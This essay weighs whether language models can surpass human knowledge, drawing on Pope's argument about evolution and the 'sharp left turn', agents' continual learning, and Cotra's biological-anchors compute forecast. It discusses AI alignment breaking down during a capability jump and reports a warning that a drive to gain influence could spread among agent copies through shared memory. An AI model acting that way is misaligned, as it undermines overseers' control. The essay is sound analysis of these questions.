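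Karpathy rejects the comparison with animals for a different reason. Evolution shaped animal brains, while developers train language models to imitate documents that people wrote. In his 2025 post *Animals vs. Ghosts*, quoted in the blog entry *speaking with ghosts*, he described the models as ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents with some sprinkle on top". But he regarded them as a kind of intelligence and thought further training might make them more like animals.

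Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more definite about the limits of language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects that they will never become superintelligent, even with additional training by reinforcement learning, and that a different kind of AI with a simpler core will. His test is whether they could found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other intelligent being, as groups of people can. He expects that language models will always need people to assign them tasks and keep a project like that on track. He doesn't argue for this prediction in the essay, and says that events should show fairly soon whether it is right.

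Reinforcement learning is the most obvious way past the ceiling, because it rewards a model for succeeding at a task and not for resembling a human author. Since 2024, developers have used it heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

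1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success to learn from. At one in a billion per attempt, that chance falls to about one in a million. A language model that first imitates people can raise its chance of success per attempt enough to make trial and error practical. This reverses the order in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, where animals had to learn by themselves before there was anything to copy.

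The best evidence on whether models can get past what people already know comes from mathematics in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification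 of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

No model could have copied these results, because nobody had written them down. They show that models are not limited to existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics. A defender of the cultural view could reply that a new proof may combine known techniques in a new way, but a great deal of human mathematics does too, so this would be a weak limit on what models can do.

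Human guidance doesn't explain all of it either. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But an unreleased OpenAI model had worked in most cases without such guidance on the 722 manuscripts that the company posted in October, which contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. People chose the problems, but Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 of them, mostly with a single prompt each. A day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*.

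In 2025, Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to answer the objection that if a much better kind of AI existed, somebody would already have found it. He noted that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof, and that even billions of dollars might not have. The proof doesn't refute his answer, because important ideas can clearly remain undiscovered for a long time. But he also thought that language models would help researchers find the next kind of AI only as software libraries and search engines do, which is harder to believe of a system that can do much of the work on a famous open problem.

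Mathematics is still an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a formal proof in full, so a model can make many attempts and get reliable feedback without a person judging each one. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, and a new company's results may take years to arrive. The proofs therefore don't show that a model would pass Byrnes's test. There could still be a weaker ceiling, with models going well beyond human knowledge where answers are easy to check and staying closer to it elsewhere.

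Models learn from a fairly constant stock of human knowledge, which can help explain a gradual rise towards human ability. This is a weaker reason to expect gradual progress past that ceiling, because it barely applies to systems that improve through trial and error or add to the stock themselves. Quanta Magazine (2026), in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Future models will therefore learn mathematics partly from the work of earlier ones.

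## Evolution discarded what each animal learned

The cultural account explains why human abilities rose quickly, but not how large the effect should have been. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a rough estimate in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). "Sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a sudden leap in an AI's capabilities without a matching improvement in its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend. People who expect such a leap often describe human history as one learning process inside another. Evolution, the outer process, slowly built brains. Brains, the inner process, learn much faster than evolution, and their gains soon became far larger. These people think training might likewise build something inside a neural network that learns faster than training can.

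Pope accepts most of this description of human history. He disputes the reason for the speed.

### One generation of animals and one of humans

In Pope's account, animals spend their lives learning through billions of small changes to their brains. When they die, everything they learned is lost. Some leave more offspring than others, so the species' mix of genes shifts slightly. The next generation inherits only those genes and has to start learning from nothing.

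A human generation goes through the same steps, except that people pass on part of what they know before they die, so their children start with better material to learn from.

Suppose a brain makes two updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, each person makes roughly 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation's culture, culture still gains some 120,000 updates per person, so it changes about 100,000 times faster than genes.

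The comparison is crude because it treats one brain update as equal to one round of natural selection, and there is no common unit for the two. Pope thinks this understates the difference, since brains are probably better learners. Even if only one part in ten million of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would still be about a hundred times faster than natural selection.

On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly and didn't need to change suddenly. The improvement made little difference for a long time because each generation lost an enormous amount of what it had learned, until humans began to keep some of it.

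### What AI developers throw away

AI development would have a similar reserve if developers worked the way evolution did. They would start millions of small networks, let each one learn for billions of steps, change the design slightly, delete all the networks and begin again. Nobody does this, because it would waste hardware. Developers get more from settling the design with small networks and then spending most of their budget on a single large one. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute in total as the final training run.

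Developers do lose something when they train a new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times more compute than the last, which limits what they could recover. If every run is *r* times the size of the one before, all the earlier runs together amount to

1/*r* + 1/*r*² + 1/*r*³ + … = 1/(*r* − 1)

of the latest run. That is half of it if runs triple in size, and a ninth if they grow tenfold. Several companies train large models at the same time, which raises the total by a factor of several. None of this comes near 100,000.

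Pope lists what a developer would have to do for the human jump to happen again by the same mechanism:

1. Deliberately build an inner learning process whose training objective doesn't mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power, meaning capacity to search for improvements, than the outer process has.
3. Let it run without any supervision or limits.

He compares this to a company making cars with landmines for hubcaps. If the cars exploded, other carmakers would learn nothing useful from the explosions. He concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, then forecasters have no reason to mention evolution at all, even as an illustration.

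He thinks AI could still advance very fast by contributing to AI research, or by gathering its own training data, for example through rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

### Did other animals really lose everything?

The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted several people to write replies. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the essay's biology. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do so. Kulveit takes these "mirror neurons"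 as a sign that monkeys already had a high-capacity channel for imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that evolution left this capacity unused.

Pope's figures strengthen this objection. With 1.2 billion updates in a lifetime, culture should match the pace of genetic evolution once animals pass on one part in 1.2 billion of what they learn. A young chimpanzee that learns a single useful habit from its mother has surely received more than that, yet chimpanzees have nothing like human technology. The amount passed between generations therefore can't be the whole explanation.

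One reader of Kulveit's reply suggested repairing Pope's argument by saying that other animals may pass things on but don't keep improving them. This fits the simulations by Lewis and Laland and by Muthukrishna and colleagues, where culture built up only once animals copied accurately enough. It also fits Herrmann and colleagues' finding that chimpanzees did poorly when shown a solution to copy, regardless of what their neurons were doing. But if what animals learned could build up only once copying became accurate enough, the human jump did involve a threshold in ability, and Pope had said there was nothing left to explain beyond evolution's wastefulness.

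Kulveit prefers another explanation, in which culture was a second evolutionary search. Ideas spread, varied and competed across many brains at once, much faster than genes could, and this search found fire, flexible language and trade. Our ancestors may have been able to pass enough information between generations long before that, but had nothing very valuable to pass on. He imagines a fantasy world where an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. In that world, a better memory for strings achieves little until somebody finds the right one by chance, which causes a sudden change.

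He claims only that nobody knows enough about early culture to rule this out, so Pope can't assume that we understand the mechanism. This seems right, and it also weakens the hominin analogy, because if we can't tell what caused the human jump, we can't tell whether AI development contains the same cause.

### Whether an explained jump is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes Pope's rule of inference. Mowshowitz argues that the rule would rule out almost every historical comparison, since the mechanism behind a past event rarely carries over exactly to a new case. He also asks readers to imagine that civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress to reach its present state, and that people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He argues that this history would surely make us worry less about a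 sharp left turn, so the actual history must be a reason to worry more.

Pope replied in the comments in terms of probabilities. Soares's argument works only if the human jump was very likely given a general tendency towards such jumps, and very unlikely without one. Pope thought evolution's wastefulness made the jump nearly certain either way, in which case it isn't evidence for or against a general tendency. He considered the imaginary history close to impossible.

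Pope and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to. Christiano's limit on the ape evidence applies here too. If *q* is the probability that Pope's mechanism was enough by itself to cause the human jump, observing the jump can multiply the odds of a general tendency by at most 1/*q*. Someone who starts out thinking a general tendency is 10 percent likely, and is 90 percent sure of Pope's mechanism, should end no higher than about 11 percent. If they are only 50 percent sure of the mechanism, the limit is about 18 percent. Pope is right that a good explanation leaves very little evidence for a general tendency, but Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong, because nobody should be certain of an explanation that people worked out after seeing the result.

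Mowshowitz then accepted that if evolution was bound to produce the jump, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms directly. He thought they cite it because most of them wouldn't find the mechanisms obvious without the example.

Mowshowitz also found the three conditions arbitrary. He saw no reason why a developer must build the inner process deliberately, or why it must be billions of times stronger when being better at the relevant task would be enough. Pope answered that he was listing what a repeat *by the same mechanism* would need, and had never said that other causes were impossible. Some of the remaining dispute is over what "sharp left turn" means. Mowshowitz thought that AIs doing AI research could lead to vast superintelligence within years, and called that sharp enough. For Pope, a sharp left turn also requires existing alignment to break down, so a fast takeoff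 alone doesn't count.

Steven Byrnes tried to find the three conditions in the AI industry as a whole. He treated each company's training run as an inner process, and the slow competition in which successful methods attract imitators and funding as the outer one. Pope replied that no company would suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more compute than its predecessors. Byrnes thought this missed the point, because a better algorithm could make one run far more capable than the last without any such increase. Pope agreed that a better algorithm was a likelier source of a sudden jump in capability, but said this had nothing to do with how humans became so capable.

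### Learning without new data

Byrnes's main objection was that AI lacked another ability humans have, which is to learn autonomously, without new data. In a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he wrote that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. The language models of 2023 could not improve in this way. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar games by playing against itself, could, and it went from nothing to superhuman play within days. Byrnes expected somebody to make autonomous learning work for language models eventually, and thought that this could start a fast takeoff.

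Another commenter saw no reason to single out autonomous learning, since any large and sudden improvement in algorithms would speed up AI. Crude forms of autonomous learning already existed, so the commenter thought it might arrive in small steps, like most other techniques. The commenter believed developers had neglected it mainly because getting more human text was easier.

Pope answered that a system can teach itself only where it can judge its own work better than it can produce it, as in chess or formal mathematics. In most other fields, the scores it gives itself eventually diverge from real quality, and it stops improving.

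Byrnes returned to this in his 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, noting that people built almost all of mathematics before proof checkers existed. They relied on a sense of whether an idea was plausible and fitted with what they knew. This sense improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers, and it also works outside mathematics. He argued that scientific progress needs people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope had explained sharing at length but left out selecting and building. Byrnes found no significant sign of all three together in the AI models then available to the public, though he wouldn't rule out their appearing within a year.

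Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain and its drives 100,000 years ago, sets humans going and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people have essentially the same brains but have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Nobody redesigned them along the way, so their progress also differs from that of AI systems that improve by building better AI systems. Byrnes adds that this can't have been a one-time gain from acquiring science, because he expects Ev to be even more surprised if she returns after another 100,000 years.

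This is a better argument than the one from apes because it depends on whether AI has a specific ability. It is less informative about speed. Byrnes himself would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even with Alpöge's guidance, also suggests that models now have some of the judgement he described. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but it can't determine which of countless valid steps are worth taking.

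### What agents remember

Kulveit ended his reply by pointing out that a model doesn't remember what people tell it, a weakness Karpathy later described. Pope had counted the compute that developers use for training, but a model also does a lot of work after training, and by default it doesn't retain what it learns from that work. This loss is much more like the waste Pope described in animals than anything in a training run is.

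According to *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the opening post of a 2026 series, AI agents were collectively gaining research experience much faster than any person, but were still not as good at carrying out a whole research project as people with years of practice. The post counts any lasting change during use as continual learning, such as an agent adding to a store of notes, revising the software that runs it, making itself new tools or adjusting its own parameters.

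Notes are the most developed of these. Programming agents routinely read files of advice and lessons saved from earlier work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 simply because models keep getting better at using them. Some models still use notes badly. Kimi K2.5, for example, tended to treat any note at the start of its context as important, even an irrelevant one that Claude would ignore.

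Byrnes doubts that notes are enough. He argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a network can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people, however much text fits in its context window. If language models do gain this ability, he thinks it will come from ordinary code that collects data and keeps retraining them.

Changing the parameters is harder, because careless updates can damage skills a model already has. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that such learning is closer than most people assume. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has retrained its model on users' sessions as often as every five hours. In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan had a model with 27 billion parameters study its own failures on mathematics problems and edit itself. The model found an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers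 from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern, as Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Stephen Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought people might come to see the paper as a major turning point. However, the edit corrected a fault, which is much less than building up knowledge over a career.

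Some developers want to eliminate the loss of learning between generations of models. Letta's *Continual learning* describes agents that run perpetually and carry their memories from one model to its successors. If that worked, it would be a fairly close counterpart to human culture.

If people used a model so heavily that it did a hundred times more computation in use than in training, saving everything it learned in use would release at most a hundredfold reserve, compared with the billionfold reserve in Pope's account of evolution. A hundredfold gain would matter a great deal if it came all at once, but notes and frequent retraining already use up part of that reserve.

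Kulveit's version of human history is more worrying, because the size of the reserve hardly matters in it. Agents that share a memory would copy some lessons more than others, which could start the kind of search that he thinks culture started. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* warns that a drive to gain influence might spread from copy to copy in this way. Whether useful knowledge would also spread depends on how reliably agents can tell good lessons from bad ones.

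## Evolution turned into a quantity of compute

Pope treated evolution as a slow learning process and asked how much faster culture was. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had already estimated how many operations all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. She took the total as one guess at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. That estimate doesn't depend on whether human abilities rose slowly or suddenly.

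Transformative AI (the "TAI" of the title) is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took this to mean a tenfold rise in the economic growth rate, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### From operations to a date

Since the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others had estimated the brain's processing power and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when an equally powerful computer became cheap. Their predictions usually fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that such forecasts left out the computation needed to find the right program to run on that computer. Training is a search for that program, and it takes far more computation than running the program once it is found.

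Another way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from its abilities so far, but Cotra thought these were too hard to measure. One person might measure progress by the share of jobs AI has automated, while another might compare its abilities with those of a bee, then a fish, a bird and a primate, and their forecasts can differ by centuries. Compute is easier to measure because it can be counted in operations.

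Her forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, as a probability distribution.
2. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Project how many FLOP the best-funded developer could buy each year.
4. Find the probability, for each year, that the developer can afford the requirement.

In the third step, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three and a half years. While these trends last, the gap between the compute a developer needs and the compute it can afford shrinks tenfold roughly every two and a half years. A tenfold error in the first step therefore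 moves the date by only a few years. This matters because Cotra's distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the result was about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her median.

### Adding up the worms

The evolution anchor is the product of three rough guesses.

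The first nervous systems probably appeared some 600 million years (about 10¹⁶ seconds) ago, around the time that animals split from other complex life.

Most animals with neurons are tiny. Nematodes are mostly microscopic worms. Somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any moment, and Cotra took 10²¹ as their average population over the whole period.

The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. Cotra assumed that its nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, or roughly one operation per connection. The total is then

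10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The budget for intelligence is based on worms because all the nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than the 7 × 10²⁴ of seven billion human brains. Humans have numbered in the billions only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been about as numerous as they are now for most of the period.

Cotra had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She believed that engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, which was a reason to lower the figure. She left the median at 10⁴¹ anyway, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of animals with hardly any neurons.

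She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent in her forecast. She assumed that better algorithms would halve its compute requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of five orders of magnitude, bringing it to about 10³⁶ by 2100. At that pace, the requirement would reach the limit in about 33 years, so the 2100 figure depends more on the limit she chose than on the pace.

### Smaller budgets from the same biology

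Cotra's lowest budget is the lifetime anchor. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Cotra raised the median by a factor of 1,000 because AI systems need much more practice than people. AlphaStar, for example, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. She raised the median again, to 10²⁸ FLOP, because somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if a budget that companies could easily afford were enough.

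Three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a model that runs on about ten times as much computation as a human brain, since human designs are often less efficient than biological ones. Such a model would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The cost of training it is

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra calls the middle term the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. A *StarCraft* player may wait ten minutes to find out whether it won, and a student may spend an hour on a hard textbook problem before checking the answer. For an animal under natural selection, the horizon is the years it takes to reproduce.

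Cotra estimated that training a model with *P* parameters takes 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸ data points. Her example was a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, in about an hour. She supposed that it needs three billion parameters, and so about 6 × 10¹⁰ data points, each lasting 3,600 seconds. At 10¹¹ FLOP per second, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. She thought the cost might explain why nobody had trained such a model.

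Evolution also affects these anchors. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, an ability that natural selection had probably improved over hundreds of millions of generations. If it takes a whole generation to tell which of two animals learns better, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models does. She therefore used horizons of around a year in her default case, which she considered somewhat conservative.

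Developers might be able to avoid such long horizons. A model can imitate experts or receive human feedback on each step, and skills practised on short tasks may carry over to long ones. It is very uncertain how much this would help. Suppose a share *q* of the training data comes from one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder from ten-second tasks, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2 and 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8.

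The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but greatly reduces the number of parameters. Evolution searched through genomes rather than every possible brain, and a human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. If a model needed only one parameter per byte, training would be far cheaper. Cotra doubted this, because a mouse genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size set the cost, training the video game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and somebody should have managed it.

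| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Assumed median by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 10% |

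The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

### Evolution as a ceiling

The evolution anchor had only a tenth of the weight, so its effect on the median date was modest. It was more useful as an upper bound. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with as much computation as it used should be able to do at least as well. Cotra put a 90 percent probability on that amount of computation or less being enough. She could see a case for 75 percent, but not for 50 percent or less.

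Her best evidence was that AI systems already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, using far less computation. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal nervous systems perform in a second. If equal computation meant equal ability, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She also noted that 10⁴¹ FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford in 2020. Experts who doubted that existing methods could produce transformative AI had rarely considered what those methods might do with that much computation.

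Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called the evolution estimate very conservative. He argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* that machine learning makes much faster progress than the trial and error of natural selection. He also defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Yudkowsky rejected the approach altogether, because he expected advanced AI to depend on algorithms quite unlike those of 2020.

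An upper bound has to include everything that rerunning evolution would require, and critics argued that Cotra's didn't.

### The price of a world

Evolution already had a physical world to work in, but a developer would have to simulate one. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* therefore objected that a compute estimate covering only nervous systems is not a true upper bound.

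*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates how much compute his examples would add. Over a billion years, a computer able to play *Minecraft* would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an atmospheric simulation would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹. However, these figures cover only a single simulation shared by all 10²¹ worms. Each worm's nervous system takes only 10⁴ FLOP per second, so the environment would account for most of the compute if it took more than that per worm. If each worm's environment took as much compute as one copy of *Minecraft*, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. A blogger estimated that simulating living things atom by atom would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, even with an implausibly low one FLOP per atom per second.

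Before Cotra's report, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) argued in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that evolving intelligence probably doesn't require a realistic simulation of nature. They thought it might even work better in an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning, since nature also rewards fast instincts and sharp eyesight. This is plausible, but it changes what the compute estimate measures. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. They decided that such an estimate would depend on speculation about what evolution might have needed, when the anchor was meant to use what evolution actually took.

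Shulman and Bostrom also listed ways in which natural selection is inefficient as a search for intelligence. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of the selection is for winning contests between immune systems and parasites. In dangerous surroundings, animals die before they can benefit from better learning. An engineer could avoid all of this, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of compute.

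They had made their own estimate of the compute needed by counting neurons, mainly in insects. Rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, or roughly 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Cotra's figure is towards the low end of this range. The range is wide mostly because of disagreement about how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

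### Whether Earth was lucky

Rerunning evolution once might not be enough. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky, a developer might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success, and 10⁴¹ FLOP would be far too low as an upper bound on the compute needed.

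How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group, such as everyone God created. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so finding yourself there makes heads a hundred times more likely than tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times more likely before you see your room number, and the two effects cancel out.

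People who accept the self-indication assumption have little reason to worry that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so our existence favours that possibility by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. Almost no other evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

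Without self-indication, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from events that weren't necessary for observers to exist. The best examples are cases where an ability evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Since then, octopuses, crows and elephants have each developed complex learning and memory separately from us, so those abilities are probably not very hard to evolve from such a creature.

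In a set of slides, Shulman noted that luck could still have come earlier, if the worm's nervous system was unusually easy to build on, or later, if the step from octopus or chimpanzee intelligence to ours was very hard. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last step was hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

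Ege Erdil, whose estimates Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed, thought that allowing for luck should raise the evolution anchor by at most six orders of magnitude. He also gave a reason not to raise it at all, which adds numbers to Yudkowsky's lockpicker argument. The most recent of the very unlikely steps should have happened around 300 million years ago, but everything that matters for general intelligence may have appeared within the last ten million, so it may not have required such a step. The argument fails if general intelligence also depended on a lucky feature of a much older nervous system, and the shared worm ancestor leaves that possibility open.

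### Counting sunlight

Erdil also proposed a way to avoid counting animals. Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, almost all of it from the Sun. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, so Earth's energy budget allows 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.

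Erdil then lowered this figure by around 11 orders of magnitude, because Earth's surface is near 300 kelvin, one FLOP probably takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. This left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Some later writing gives 10⁴⁵ as the evolution anchor, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.

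In their 2023 reassessment, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the amount of computation a human gets from a joule. They reasoned that this is more than the average process on Earth gets, so it should still give an upper bound. Using the whole body's energy needs, they got a maximum of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a best guess near 2 × 10³⁷. Using only the brain's, they got a maximum of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and a best guess near 9 × 10³⁷.

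Their maximums are close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A human body uses about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gets about 10¹³ FLOP from each joule the body consumes. At that rate, Earth's whole energy budget over a billion years would yield about 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. A total near 10⁴⁰ requires assuming that only about a millionth of the energy went into computation, and nobody has measured that share.

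Ahuja and Schmidt warned that their conversion from energy to FLOP might be fundamentally flawed, and that simulating a natural process could take more energy than the process itself. They also noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what Cotra's ancestral population performs in two seconds. Taken literally, the anchor implies that GPT-4 should be about as capable as a worm. Cotra had used the same kind of mismatch to argue that the ceiling was generous, but it is also a reason to doubt that operations are a good measure of what evolution achieved.

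### What the total leaves out

The period separating humans from chimpanzees adds almost nothing to this estimate. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under ten million. If a population of ten million with modern brains had existed for all six million years since the split from chimpanzees, it would have performed about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, or 0.002 percent of the evolution anchor. The total would still be about 10⁴¹ FLOP if that period had been ten times as long or had never happened.

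The total also leaves out culture. An operation counts the same whether or not the animal passed on what it learned, although Pope attributes the rapid rise in human abilities to this difference. A faithful rerun of evolution would also produce people with modern brains but no accumulated knowledge. Language models start with that knowledge, so a developer may not need to repeat all the work that came before it.

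The method also can't show whether there is a threshold. It gives the probability that a developer can afford enough computation in a given year, but not what a model trained on a tenth of that amount could do. Such a model might do most of what a transformative model can do, or almost none of it, and the forecast date would be the same. Cotra had a view on this, but she assumed it rather than deriving it from the method. She doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it implied that economic growth would jump straight from about 3 percent a year to 30 percent, when technology usually improves more continuously. Getting a takeoff speed from her method requires an estimate of what AI could do with less than the full amount of computation. The researcher Tom Davidson later made such an estimate.

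## How the compute forecast fared against events

Early critics of Cotra's forecast mostly objected to the biology behind her compute requirement. Events have since shown that the trends she used to turn that requirement into a date were far off, which is one reason forecasters now pay more attention to trends.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky responded to Cotra in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imagined conversations with people who had tried to use the brain to predict when advanced AI would arrive. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. They reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

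Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted on a graph, and ignorance of either of the others ruins the forecast.

Yudkowsky denied that biology could fill this gap. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either would use it. In about 2006 he had seen a version of the evolution anchor, with a total near 10⁴³ operations, and dismissed it as absurdly high. It assumed that researchers would learn nothing that let them design minds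 more efficiently than evolution did.

The energy comparison goes too far, because language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computation. Computation is therefore worth tracking, but this pattern doesn't show how much computation corresponds to a human mind.

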